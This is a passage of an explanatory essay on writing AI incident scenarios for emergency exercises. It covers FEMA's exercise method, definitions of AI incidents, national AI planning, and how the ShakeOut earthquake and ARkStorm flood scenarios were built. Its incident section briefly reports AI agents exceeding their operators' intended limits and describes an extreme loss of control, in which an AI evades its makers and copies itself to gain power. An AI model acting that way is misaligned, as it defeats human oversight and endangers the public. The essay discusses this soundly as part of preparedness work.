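# AI incident scenarios for government emergency exercises, and what earthquake, flood and solar storm scenarios can teach their authors

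## Emergency exercises, scenarios and AI incidents

In an emergency exercise, officials, emergency crews and private companies rehearse their response to an invented event. Observers record what they do, and the organisers then write down what should change before a real disaster. Governments have run such exercises for decades on earthquakes, floods and other natural hazards. For some of the best known, physical scientists, engineers and emergency managers wrote the invented event together. Exercises on artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer. The people who write them have few past disasters to study and no settled science of how an AI failure would spread through a country's services, so they need other ways to make an invented event believable enough to base plans on.

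### How an exercise runs

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set out the common American method for emergency exercises in a manual, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The programme is still running, and FEMA sought public comment on its documentation in June 2026 through a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

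Planning starts when senior leaders choose priorities, which planners turn into objectives that an observer can check. FEMA's sample objective requires the staff of an imaginary Central City to send a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. Planners choose a scenario only after settling the objectives. A scenario is a specific, detailed account of one hypothetical event that the players will face. FEMA wants it to be plausible, realistic and challenging. It should contain the conditions that let players show what they can do, technical details such as the date and the damage, and a narrative that connects them.

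Because of this order, a planner who wants to test public warning can pick almost any hazard that calls for a warning, and the objective doesn't require anyone to check whether the scenario describes the damage accurately.

During play, staff called controllers give the players injects, pieces of new information meant to make them act. In operations-based exercises, the injects come from a master list, a timetable that pairs each one with the player who should receive it and the action the planners expect. If the players do nothing, controllers can use spare injects to prompt them. Planners also write a document called the ground truth, which fixes the details of the scenario that must stay the same throughout. The name is a little misleading, because the document keeps the story consistent but doesn't ensure that it is correct.

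Evaluators watch and take notes, and FEMA prefers people who know the work they are watching. They carry guides that list critical tasks with measurable targets, such as containing hazardous releases at a given number of sites within a given time. Afterwards they ask what happened, what should have happened under existing plans, and why the two differed. Players give their own account at a hotwash, a meeting held straight after play. All this goes into an after-action report, along with a list of corrective actions that the organisations are supposed to track until they are finished.

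That last stage can be slow. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise the UK has held, involved government departments, local emergency planners, businesses and charities over three core days. Its early findings fed into a national strategy in March 2026, but that July the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British emergency planning, was still aiming to deliver the full report in winter 2026, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

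The procedure also relies on existing plans. Without a plan, evaluators can usefully record that the players had nothing to follow, but they have no standard for grading anyone's performance.

### Tabletop and operations-based exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their response to a scenario without moving people or equipment. A facilitator presents the event and a list of problems, and the players discuss them in what FEMA calls a no-fault environment. The format is good at exposing confusion about roles. For example, an afternoon's discussion can reveal that two agencies each believe the other has the authority to order a shutdown. But it cannot show whether people are able to do what they describe. If an official says they would call the water company, the exercise doesn't test whether anyone there would answer at three in the morning.

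In operations-based exercises, staff perform their actual tasks. The smallest is a drill, which checks a single function. In a functional exercise, managers and their staff run an emergency centre in real time, but the movement of crews and vehicles is usually only simulated. In a full-scale exercise, the crews and vehicles actually move. Evaluators can time these activities and count the shortages. The exercises require money and months of preparation, and they carry some physical risk for participants.

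Operations-based exercises also need more preparation. FEMA expects organisations to have clearly defined plans and procedures before a drill, and recommends that they build up from simpler exercises to harder ones over several years. A new kind of emergency, for which few plans exist, therefore tends to be covered first in a tabletop exercise.

Like a tabletop exercise, a game uses no actual resources, but it has rules and often competing teams. Its designers can script the consequences of the players' decisions beforehand or work them out during play. Working them out during play avoids a weakness of many scripted discussions, in which the disaster unfolds the same way whatever the participants decide.

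Neither discussing a response nor carrying it out tests whether the scenario is realistic. If power returns after two days in the scenario but would be out for two weeks in a real event of that kind, the players may perform perfectly and still learn the wrong lesson.

### Scenarios, forecasts and worst cases

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or about how probable it is. A scenario is a claim only that an event could happen and would have certain consequences if it did. Governments also use the word "scenario" more loosely. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes five scenarios that the UK's Government Office for Science published in July 2026 as a structured way of exploring "plausible AI futures". Those help officials check whether a policy would work in different futures. Players in an emergency exercise need a narrower scenario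 that describes one event, with a time, a place and a list of what has broken.

A probabilistic risk assessment takes in every event of a given kind and weights each by its chance of occurring. FEMA and the US Geological Survey produce one for earthquakes, and FEMA (2026) announced an updated version in August. Its main result is the average annualised loss. In simplified form, the calculation multiplies the yearly probability of each possible earthquake by the damage it would do, and adds up the products:

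average yearly loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

where p is the probability and L the loss. An earthquake with a 1-in-200 chance each year and $100 billion of damage would add $500 million to the total. A legislature can use such figures to compare regions or to decide what stronger building codes are worth. An emergency manager can do little with them on the morning of the earthquake, because the averaging has removed the particular bridges and hospitals.

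The third concept related to the scenario is the worst case, which has no limit if taken literally, since one can always add another failure. British planners therefore use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate its likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious threats, which can change faster. In the scenario for a future pandemic, up to half the population falls ill, and the likelihood is 5 to 25 per cent.

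A single scenario of this sort can narrow planners' thinking. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that, before Covid-19, the British pandemic scenario was based on influenza. The government has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread, and is reviewing its method partly so that it can consider several scenarios for a single risk.

Technical grounding makes a scenario useful rather than merely vivid. It means that a reader can trace each consequence to evidence, a model or the judgement of a named expert. If a scenario has a city losing piped water for three weeks, a grounded version would include the record of broken pipes from earlier earthquakes, a calculation of how shaking damages pipes of that age, or the names of the water engineers who estimated the repair time. Without any of these, a sceptical utility manager cannot examine or dispute the reasoning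 behind the three-week figure.

FEMA's method allows, but does not require, planners to have specialists vet the scenario and to use computer models for things that are hard to stage, such as the spread of a disease or of radiation. The UK has a stronger check, in which panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, review the risks in its national assessment. Expert review gives a scenario more authority, but outsiders can judge the result only if the panel's reasons are public too.

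A scenario can be grounded without a probability for the event as a whole. Seismologists know a good deal about how often a fault slips, but no comparable record exists for serious AI failures. An author can still ask what would follow if one occurred, and show each step of the reasoning.

### What counts as an AI incident

The broadest official definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote it, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, after reviewing more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.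 Events in which harm is only plausible, including near misses, are "AI hazards".

This covers many events that no emergency manager would call an emergency, including copyright infringement and damage to a company's reputation. Perset and Aranda therefore add levels of severity. A serious incident involves harm such as a death or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Read literally, that phrase excludes a week-long blackout that engineers fully repair, although a single death in the blackout would make it a serious incident. The most severe level is the AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Perset and Aranda adapted that wording from the United Nations disaster office and the Red Cross, and it comes closest to what national exercises are for.

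California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The harm need not have occurred yet, so developers may have to report an event that the OECD would classify as a hazard. China's 2025 guidelines for generative AI services classify incidents by type of security failure. Their ten categories include content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

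For emergency planning, the practical definition of an AI incident is the wider one, which covers any event in which an AI system's failure, misuse or compromise causes or threatens harm. Responders have to act on threats, and an exercise that began only after people were hurt would leave out the hours when responders could still prevent the harm.

Incidents also differ in how they start. In an accident, the system fails while people are using it as intended, as when software that controls a pumping station misreads a sensor and shuts off the water. Misuse is when someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, such as a criminal who uses it to speed up cyberattacks. Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous system. Zhang and colleagues describe the extreme form, in which an AI evades its makers and acquires resources to copy itself and gain power.

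Milder cases have already occurred. The UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that over the summer several AI agents, working alone on tasks for hours or days, had taken consequential actions their operators never intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents. The incidents are evidence that agents can get past the limits set for them, but they do not establish how probable the extreme form is. The House of Lords Library describes both its likelihood and its impact as uncertain.

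Whether an incident is an accident, misuse or loss of control affects who should take part in the exercise. After an accident, the operator normally wants to help and can switch to a backup. Misuse brings in the police and intelligence services. After a loss of control, responders may need the developer and the data centre to help stop a system that keeps running. In the first hours, responders may not know which type of incident they face.

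### AI in national emergency planning

China has gone furthest in including AI in its general emergency system. Its new National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues take the plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, by which they mean events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

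Inclusion in a list is weak evidence for that reading. According to Chinascope's English summary, the plan covers four familiar groups of emergencies (natural disasters, accidents, public health and social security), and AI is not a separate group.

The operational detail is in guidelines that TC260, a national standards committee, issued in September 2025 for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidelines rank incidents at four levels of severity, based partly on the importance of the affected service and its data and on the size of the business losses. They also divide the work into the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Companies thus have a framework that officials already know from floods and epidemics. But Zhang and colleagues concede that Chinese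 AI rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and security breaches, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and some of the most concrete duties come from the states. Besides California's 24-hour rule, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Such a report alerts a state government but does not settle who then takes charge. At the federal level, AI was a major subtheme of the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March 2026, as Defense One reported in *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had already held exercises on AI incidents in 2024.

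The UK's position changed during 2026. British planners separate acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which weaken a country over years. The government's guide to its July 2026 register of 95 risks lists AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials use a separate method to assess chronic risks and ask how each might worsen the acute ones, so AI appears in the register mainly as something that makes a cyberattack or another listed emergency worse.

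Earlier in the year, an MP had asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a separate AI risk register, held by the science and technology department, already contained them, but he did not promise to include them in the next register. An MP also asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. Narayan's reply in March, also headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed research programmes but no such mechanism.

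By autumn the tone had changed, and Narayan's September statement warned that AI was advancing quickly. Tests by the AI Security Institute had found that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. A scenario that depends on what AI can do may therefore go out of date within months, a problem that earthquake scenarios do not have. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures. It includes changes to legislation and new arrangements for incident response, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). Seven weeks later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and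 called on other nations to support that principle, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

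## How the ShakeOut earthquake scenario was built

ShakeOut is a scenario of a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas Fault, which runs through the desert and mountains east and north of Los Angeles. The US Geological Survey (USGS) and the California Geological Survey published it in May 2008, with contributions from more than 300 scientists, engineers, utility operators and emergency officials. They set the earthquake at 10:00 a.m. on Thursday 13 November 2008 and worked out its consequences across eight counties with more than 20 million people, from the first movement of the fault to the trade lost weeks afterwards.

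The project grew out of workshops at which the USGS asked local officials and emergency managers what they needed from scientists. With Hurricane Katrina in mind, they most wanted scenarios that put numbers on a disaster's consequences. *The ShakeOut Scenario* (Jones, Bernknopf and colleagues, 2008) describes a further aim of correcting a local misconception. Many people who had lived through the magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake in 1994 believed they knew what the next one would be like. But Northridge shook buildings for only 7 to 15 seconds, and people could drive out of even the hardest-hit areas in five minutes. An earthquake of ShakeOut's size would last nearly two minutes, and the neighbouring cities would need help too.

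The team had to finish by 5 May 2008, when planners met to prepare Golden Guardian, a California emergency exercise due that November. That deadline explains some of the shortcuts in the work.

### Choosing the earthquake

The earthquake had to be consistent with current science. It also had to be large enough, and close enough to cities, to disrupt the region for a long time, yet likely enough that nobody would dismiss it as a freak event. Keith Porter, an engineer at the University of Colorado, coordinated the estimates of physical damage. In *The ShakeOut Scenario*, an article for structural engineers, Porter (2008) adds that the earthquake had to have one specific outcome rather than a range of possible ones.

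A longer break in a fault makes a larger earthquake but happens less often. Several other faults in southern California could produce earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 or more, but thousands of years pass between their large earthquakes. The southern San Andreas has produced an earthquake of about ShakeOut's size every 150 years on average, at intervals ranging from 45 to more than 300 years.

Geologists then chose the stretch of the fault that would break, which ran 300 kilometres from Bombay Beach, on the Salton Sea, north-west to Lake Hughes. Different parts of it last broke in about 1680, in 1812 and in 1857. The southern end had gone longest without an earthquake and stored the most strain, so the team started the rupture there. They rejected the main alternative starting point, Parkfield in central California, because the 1857 earthquake had released strain at that end.

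The northern end of the rupture needed more justification. At Cow Springs, just beyond Lake Hughes, the ground slipped 7 to 7.5 metres in 1857, and there is evidence of large slips in earlier earthquakes too. Slip seems to drop off sharply south-east of the site. If that pattern is right, more strain remains to the south-east, and Lake Hughes is a reasonable place for the scenario's rupture to stop, though nobody knows whether a real one would stop there.

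The experts also disagreed about San Gorgonio Pass, where the fault's complicated structure might stop a rupture. Most thought a rupture from the south could plausibly get through. Some cited a computer simulation in support, but it treated the fault as a series of flat, vertical pieces. The judgement matters because a rupture confined to the section south of the pass would produce an earthquake of only about magnitude 7.1. After the team had set both ends of the rupture, they noticed that it closely resembled an earthquake other researchers had proposed for about 1480. This is mildly reassuring, although the earlier earthquake is itself a reconstruction.

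The amount of movement came from a simple sum:

slip = yearly slip rate × years since the last earthquake

On the southernmost section, the rate is 20 millimetres a year and 327 years had passed since the last rupture, which gives 6.54 metres of slip. At the northern end the rate is higher, at 28 millimetres a year, but only 150 years had passed, so the slip is 4.2 metres. The calculation assumes that the fault releases everything it has stored since it last broke. The rates are also uncertain. Geologists put the southern one at 20 millimetres plus or minus 3, so the slip there could be from about 5.6 to 7.5 metres.

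The team added random variation in how far the fault moved within each 30-kilometre stretch, because real faults move unevenly and a simulation with uniform movement would produce unrealistically violent shaking. In the final version, the two sides of the fault at Bombay Beach slide 13 metres past each other.

### From the fault to the shaking

The team used supercomputers to simulate seismic waves travelling through a model of the region's rock and sediment. For about 30 years engineers had predicted shaking with attenuation relations, equations fitted to the records of past earthquakes. These give the average shaking for a certain magnitude, distance and type of ground. But few instruments have recorded an earthquake as large as ShakeOut, and an average leaves out the pockets of intense shaking that do much of the damage.

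Three groups working with the Southern California Earthquake Center ran separate simulations, which are the three independent models Porter describes. Jones and colleagues count a fourth, by Chen Ji of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who used a different method and a more complex model of the underground rock. Ji's results for Los Angeles differed noticeably from the others in places, but by less than a factor of two. All four simulations had pockets of very strong shaking, lasting 45 to 60 seconds, in East Los Angeles and the San Gabriel Valley.

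This agreement is good evidence that the pockets did not come from a quirk in one program. It is weaker evidence that the earthquake itself was well chosen, because every group started from essentially the same rupture. To test how much the starting point mattered, one group also simulated the rupture starting in the north and in the middle. Shaking is strongest in the direction the rupture travels, and Los Angeles shook less in both alternatives than with the original starting point, which also had the best geological support.

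The team then compared the simulations with the newest attenuation relations. The simulated earthquake had somewhat weaker rapid vibrations and stronger slow ones than the relations predicted, but the differences were mostly within one standard deviation, the normal scatter between real earthquakes. The stronger slow vibrations became important later because they can make tall buildings sway, though they have little effect on houses.

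The team based the final maps on one simulation, by Robert Graves of the engineering firm URS. It produced an artificial seismogram for each of 25,500 points, spaced two kilometres apart. The team used these seismograms to calculate the measures that engineers rely on to predict damage, such as the ground's peak speed and the strength of the shaking at the frequencies to which different buildings respond.

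Other specialists expected the earthquake to set off between 10,000 and 100,000 landslides but relatively little liquefaction, in which wet ground behaves like a liquid. They expected little of it because the strongest shaking would occur in deserts and mountains, where the water table is low. They also simulated ten possible aftershock sequences for the first week and picked one for the drills. In that sequence, a magnitude 7.0 aftershock strikes 33 minutes after the main earthquake and a magnitude 7.2 follows 17 hours after it. The damage figures leave out both, although the second would run along the foot of the San Gabriel Mountains, close to the Los Angeles suburbs.

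### From shaking to damage

The first damage estimates came from HAZUS, FEMA's software for calculating disaster losses. HAZUS uses census and business data to estimate how many buildings of each type stand in an area. It then uses the strength of the shaking to calculate what share of each type would suffer slight, moderate, extensive or complete damage, and multiplies by the cost of repair. It also estimates casualties and lost business. The results describe neighbourhoods and can't predict the damage to a particular building.

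HAZUS comes with national data, but the team replaced much of it. They used their own shaking maps, adjusted the mix of building types on the advice of local engineers, and checked some settings against the Northridge earthquake. For Los Angeles County they also had tax assessors' records. The software's default data contained 40 per cent less commercial and industrial floor space than those records did. The team could not get similar records for the other counties in time, so Riverside and San Bernardino, two of the hardest hit, kept the default data. Jones and colleagues warn that better data might raise the losses there by 20 to 30 per cent.

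Specialists then examined the subjects that HAZUS handles poorly or not at all. Jones and colleagues list 19 studies in all. Individuals or small groups did 13 of them, on subjects from brick buildings to elevators, and expert panels did the other six, on dams and aqueducts, wastewater and debris, mass transit, surface streets, water supply, and electric power. Porter counts 18, including one on critical facilities in Palm Springs that is missing from Jones and colleagues' list. *The ShakeOut scenario* (Porter, Jones and colleagues, 2011) also gives 18.

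A typical study took a few days, although several built on the specialists' earlier research, and a panel generally met for four hours. The engineers and operators on a panel heard how hard the ground would shake and what had already happened to other services. They then had to agree on a realistic account of what would break and how long repairs would take, and suggest ways to reduce the damage. The estimated length of a power cut is therefore often based on the opinion of eight or nine people who run power systems. The report lists their names and employers, so a reader who doubts an estimate can see who made it.

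The water panel shows what operators could add to the scenario. The panel was more concerned about the small pipes under the streets than about the aqueducts that laypeople tend to worry about. Most of southern California's water comes from across the fault, but the water companies keep months of supply on the near side. The panel thought so many small pipes would break within about 10 miles of the fault that some communities could go without piped water for up to six months, and that replacing the whole network would be quicker than finding each leak. Porter's article, seven months later, describes an outage of a few days to several weeks in the most strongly shaken areas, and doesn't explain the difference. Anyone planning emergency water deliveries would have to prepare very differently for the two outages.

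### How one failure led to the next

The order of the studies mattered because services depend on one another. Electricity, water and highways were studied early, so that the specialists on fire, telecommunications and elevators had those results before they started. The report describes the disruption as a cascading failure, in which damage to one system causes failures in others.

At Cajon Pass, a gap in the mountains north of San Bernardino, a motorway, railways, pipelines, power lines and fibre-optic cables all cross the fault close together. Geologists calculated how far the fault would shift each of them, including up to 4 metres for the railway and 2.8 metres for Interstate 15. In the pipeline specialists' account, two natural gas pipelines rupture and explode, a neighbouring pipeline adds petrol to the fire, and the flames bring down the power lines. The fire, the traffic and the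 broken road delay repair crews. The railway specialist therefore counted the time needed for track repairs only from when the fires were out.

The experts argued about the explosion. The most likely spark was an electric current that the overhead power lines induce in the pipes, but the lines might lose power before the rupture reached the pass. The team kept the explosion in the scenario because gas could ignite in many other ways.

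Some dependencies are easy to miss. Riverside's buses run on natural gas and the depots store none, so the buses stop at the end of the first day for a week or two, until the gas company repairs its pipes. Mobile phone masts have batteries for about three hours, so a caller who gets through at noon may have no signal by mid-afternoon.

A weakness of passing results down a line is that some services depend on each other. The power panel thought that the Los Angeles utility could generate enough electricity for a reduced load if it had natural gas. Whether it would have gas depended on another group's work, and the panel kept its estimate conditional. Porter writes only that the researchers considered such interactions "to the extent practical". Panel members and study authors had a chance to discuss the combined findings at a symposium after all the damage estimates were complete.

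The last step was to merge the specialists' results with those from HAZUS. If the two were of the same order of magnitude, the team kept the HAZUS losses. For example, the software's results implied that about 500 brick buildings would be beyond economic repair, and the specialist estimated 900. The team treated this as agreement and left the cost unchanged, though the published description of the damage uses 900. They also ignored any difference worth less than about $100 million. Only the corrections for fire, steel high-rises, highways and buried pipes were large enough to add to the total.

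### Fire

Fire is the largest single cause of loss in the scenario, and most of the other damage contributes to it. Charles Scawthorn, a specialist in fires after earthquakes, began with the number of ignitions per household at each level of shaking in past earthquakes. He applied these rates to ShakeOut and got 1,600 fires serious enough to need a fire engine. That is only about ten times as many as at Northridge, in an area more than twenty times as large.

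But fire departments are not equipped to fight 1,600 fires at once. In dry conditions, an unchecked fire can fill a room within several minutes and a house within several more. Scawthorn estimated that 1,200 of the fires would grow too large for the first engine to control. An overloaded telephone network would keep many callers from reaching 911, and rubble and traffic would delay the crews.

Many of the crews would arrive to find little or no water. HAZUS estimated about 280,000 leaks and 71,000 complete breaks in the water pipes, and the pumps would have lost electricity.

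How far the fires spread depends on the neighbourhood. About a third of the large fires start where buildings are far enough apart to limit the spread, but they still destroy tens of city blocks. In the dense, low-rise districts of central Los Angeles and parts of Orange County, hundreds of fires merge into dozens of conflagrations, and some of those merge again and destroy hundreds of blocks. In all, the fires burn about 200 million square feet of buildings, equal to 133,000 houses. They kill about 900 people and cause $65 billion in property damage, including $40 billion for buildings (about $200 a square foot) and $25 billion for their contents.

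The evidence gets weaker along this chain. The estimated number of ignitions is based on past earthquakes, but the record includes none of this size near a modern American city. The spread of the fires depends on wind, water and the crews' decisions. Scawthorn estimated building losses at $40 billion to $100 billion, and the team used the low end. They also assumed a light breeze rather than the hot, dry Santa Ana winds that can blow in November, and they did not estimate wildfires in the hills. HAZUS couldn't serve as a check because its fire results were so low that its developer agreed the software might have a fault.

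A panel that included current and retired fire officers reviewed the study. Fire chiefs and other firefighters briefed by the team paid less attention to the number of ignitions than to whether the fires would spread, and they quickly came up with ways to find extra water and to reach fires despite blocked roads. The figures were rough but good enough for California's Seismic Safety Commission to set about convening a task force of fire service leaders to recommend solutions.

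### Eight collapses, at least one, or five

Until 1994 engineers thought that steel-framed buildings would bend in an earthquake without breaking. After the Northridge earthquake that year, inspectors found cracks in the welds between beams and columns, and the next year some steel buildings in Kobe, Japan, collapsed. Southern California had possibly several hundred high-rises with the older type of weld, and none had been through an earthquake with long, slow waves like ShakeOut's.

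Swaminathan Krishnan and Matthew Muto, of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), tested the question on computer models of three steel high-rises. Two were versions of the same 18-storey building, one designed to the 1982 building code and the other to the 1997 code, and the third was an L-shaped building of 19 storeys. The researchers placed each model at 784 points on the map, facing in two directions, once with brittle welds and once with sound ones:

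3 buildings × 784 places × 2 directions × 2 kinds of weld = 9,408 analyses

For each analysis, the Caltech researchers recorded the drift, which is how far one floor moves sideways relative to the floor below, as a percentage of the height between them. They took a drift above 5 per cent to mean that inspectors would probably declare the building unsafe, and a drift above 7.5 per cent to mean collapse. On this basis, they recommended that emergency planners assume eight collapses.

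Three structural engineers reviewed the study and ran a small analysis of their own. They agreed that the collapse of some of these buildings was "a credible scenario", but would put the number only at one or more. More runs of the same models would not have settled the disagreement over how many high-rises could fall, because the analyses covered only three designs. The region had about 800 buildings of ten storeys or more, and an engineer would have to examine the structure of each one to say which were weak.

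The team chose five collapses. Jones and colleagues give no formula for the figure, but it lies between the two opinions and contradicts neither, since the reviewers had set no upper limit. It was more a planning decision than a scientific finding. The Caltech researchers had also judged that twice as many buildings would be unsafe to enter as would collapse, and that twice as many as that would need to close temporarily. The team kept those proportions, which gave 10 buildings unsafe to enter and 20 temporarily closed.

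Jones and colleagues placed three of the high-rise collapses in Los Angeles, one near Costa Mesa and one in San Bernardino, with about 1,000 people in each building. They put the imaginary buildings on car parks, baseball fields and other empty sites, close to real high-rises of the right age, to avoid implying that any real tower was dangerous. Exercise planners could move them among real buildings, where rescue would be harder, but Jones and colleagues warned that this would make the collapses less defensible.

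Readers can follow all this because the report prints the figures of eight and "1 or more" next to the five. A fire chief who finds five collapses far-fetched can plan for one and still use the experts' work.

### Deaths and economic losses

The scenario has about 1,800 deaths, roughly half of them in the fires. Another 750 people need rapid, advanced care to survive, and about 50,000 need emergency room treatment (53,000 in the later papers). Jones and colleagues call the casualty figures very uncertain, partly because they include casualties from kinds of building failure that nobody has yet seen. The toll could rise if damaged hospitals and blocked roads kept the injured from treatment.

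The economic losses in the 2008 report add up as follows.

| Loss | Billions of 2008 dollars |
|---|---|
| Shaking damage to buildings and contents, including high-rises | 46.2 |
| Fire damage to buildings and contents | 65.0 |
| Highways and buried pipes | 1.5 |
| Business interruption | 96.2 |
| Traffic delays and relocation | 4.4 |
| **Total** | **213.3** |

Business interruption is the income that firms lose while they have no building, power, water or customers. It is hard to estimate because firms can make up part of the loss later by working extra hours, but they recover less the longer they stay closed and the more customers go elsewhere. In the scenario, the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach suffer little damage, but they close for three days without power and then run at a tenth of capacity for two weeks because the railways are cut. The economists assumed that the ports would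 eventually recover 85 per cent of the lost business.

Three years later, Porter and colleagues put the total at $191 billion. Their estimates of the burned area and of shaking damage to buildings and contents, at $46 billion, were unchanged. The change seems to come from business interruption, particularly from water outages, for which the estimate of lost business activity fell from $50 billion to $24 billion. That $26 billion drop exceeds the $22 billion difference between the totals. The 2008 team had called their report an initial publication and expected to refine it.

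Regional totals are of limited use to a town working out how it would recover. According to the USGS, researchers later reworked the estimates of damage, repair times and economic effects for two communities and extended the scenario to cover the recovery.

### The response grid

Dennis Mileti and James Goltz, who wrote the part on emergency response, reviewed half a century of research on how people and organisations behave in disasters. They presented the results in a new format, a grid of activities against time. It covers 17 functions, such as search and rescue, shelter and traffic control, at six moments from the first minutes to the end of the first week. Each moment has one column for what organisations do and another for what people do on their own. Below is a shortened version of the grid for firefighting.

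| Time | Organised response | Spontaneous response |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 minutes | None | People escape from fires |
| 30 minutes | Departments start to locate fires and set priorities | People use extinguishers and whatever else they have |
| 2 hours | Crews in the west answer calls in their own areas; crews in the east choose between fires and ask for outside help | Small fires are out; neighbours turn to other needs, such as moving the injured |
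| 24 hours | The first outside crews reach some accessible fires | Groups put out small new fires |
| 72 hours | Most outside help is in place | Residents watch for fires and report the larger ones |
| 1 week | Most major fires are out | Residents keep watching |

In the second column of the search and rescue grid, neighbours, relatives and other victims have carried out 95 per cent of the rescues by the end of the first day. They work mostly by hand and lack gloves and crowbars. This contradicts the common picture of victims waiting for professionals, and it suggests that planners could inexpensively improve rescues by teaching ordinary people how to search safely.

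The grid and the shaking maps are based on different kinds of evidence. For the grid, Mileti and Goltz applied patterns from hundreds of earlier disasters to this one, and they called the result generic. The grid describes how people usually behave and is well supported, but a city can't use it to calculate how many fire engines it will lack at noon.

### Why there is only one outcome

Scientists would normally report such results as ranges, but *Great Southern California shakeout results provide new communication strategies* (University of Colorado at Boulder, 2010) reports that the scenario's intended users did not want ranges. They needed one story, so the team gave them one realistic outcome. Porter explained in the article that research at the limits of knowledge almost always leaves scientists disagreeing, and that public disagreement leads to "ambiguity aversion", in which people prefer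 to deal with risks they know and avoid those whose size experts dispute.

A single outcome also suits exercises, because players need a definite list of what has broken rather than a range of one to eight collapsed buildings.

The team also wrote the story for people who wouldn't read a technical report. *The ShakeOut Earthquake Scenario* (Perry, Cox and colleagues, 2008) tells it minute by minute, starting ten minutes before the earthquake, with commuters already at work on the far side of the fault. A minute after the rupture begins, the Coachella Valley is shaking violently and most people in Los Angeles haven't noticed anything. In *Developing a Scenario for widespread use*, Perry, Jones and Cox (2011) credit much of the scenario's reach to this attention to users, whose needs shaped its criteria from the start. In their experience, the most effective products were highly visual, emphasised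 social science findings, and conveyed what living through the earthquake would be like. They were judging their own project, but it did reach a large audience. More than five million Californians took part in the 2008 event, though that figure doesn't measure how much better prepared they were afterwards.

Because ShakeOut describes a single earthquake, a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which numbers would barely change under different assumptions and which would double. The published total loss is $213.3 billion, to one decimal place, but it would have been about $273 billion if the fires had cost $100 billion in buildings instead of $40 billion and nothing else had changed. If the rupture had started in the north, Los Angeles would have shaken less. If the earthquake had struck at three in the morning, any offices in the five collapsed towers would have been almost empty, but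 a hotel would have been full.

Jones and colleagues tried to limit the harm by listing uses for which the scenario is unsuitable, such as deciding where to live, changing building codes or judging whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Those decisions require a probabilistic risk assessment, and ShakeOut describes a single earthquake. People who suffer little damage in the scenario should not conclude that they are safe. The ports and the Los Angeles airport have minimal damage because they are far from the fault in the scenario, and many other possible earthquakes would damage them more.

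Jones and colleagues write that "the earthquake modeled here may never happen." Large earthquakes on the San Andreas are inevitable, but the next one will probably differ from ShakeOut, and the region's next damaging earthquake could easily be on another fault. They argue for preparing anyway because much of the damage does not depend on the details. Any rupture through Cajon Pass will cut the roads, rails and pipes that cross it, whatever the exact magnitude, and a utility can act on that today. The five fallen towers let cities practice a kind of rescue that no American city has had to carry out on that scale in an earthquake.

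## ARkStorm and HayWired: scenarios for floods and failing infrastructure

After ShakeOut, the same USGS project turned to a winter storm. Its team began work on ARkStorm in October 2008 and released the scenario in January 2011. *Overview of the ARkStorm Scenario* (Porter, Wein and colleagues, 2011) estimates what several weeks of extreme rain would do to California, based on the work of 117 scientists, engineers, insurance and policy specialists and utility employees. The USGS returned to earthquakes with HayWired, which it published in three volumes between 2017 and 2021. HayWired focuses mainly on how damage to one utility disrupts the others.

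### Joining two storms

ARkStorm is short for "atmospheric river 1,000". Atmospheric rivers are streams of warm, moist air that cross the Pacific and release much of their water over California as rain and snow. In the winter of 1861–62 they brought storms for 45 days. Water covered the Central Valley for up to 300 miles, the state government moved from Sacramento to San Francisco, and the governor went to his inauguration in a rowboat. Californians know about "the Big One", but nobody alive remembers a storm like this, so Porter and colleagues thought the public underrated the danger.

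The obvious scenario was a repeat of that winter. But a weather model needs detailed starting conditions, and few instruments were recording in 1861. The team would have had to invent too much. Instead, the meteorologists joined two storms that modern instruments had measured. The first struck mainly southern California in January 1969 and the second mainly northern California in February 1986. They also made the 1969 storm stall for a day at its height, so that the total rainfall would roughly match the sparse records from 1861–62:

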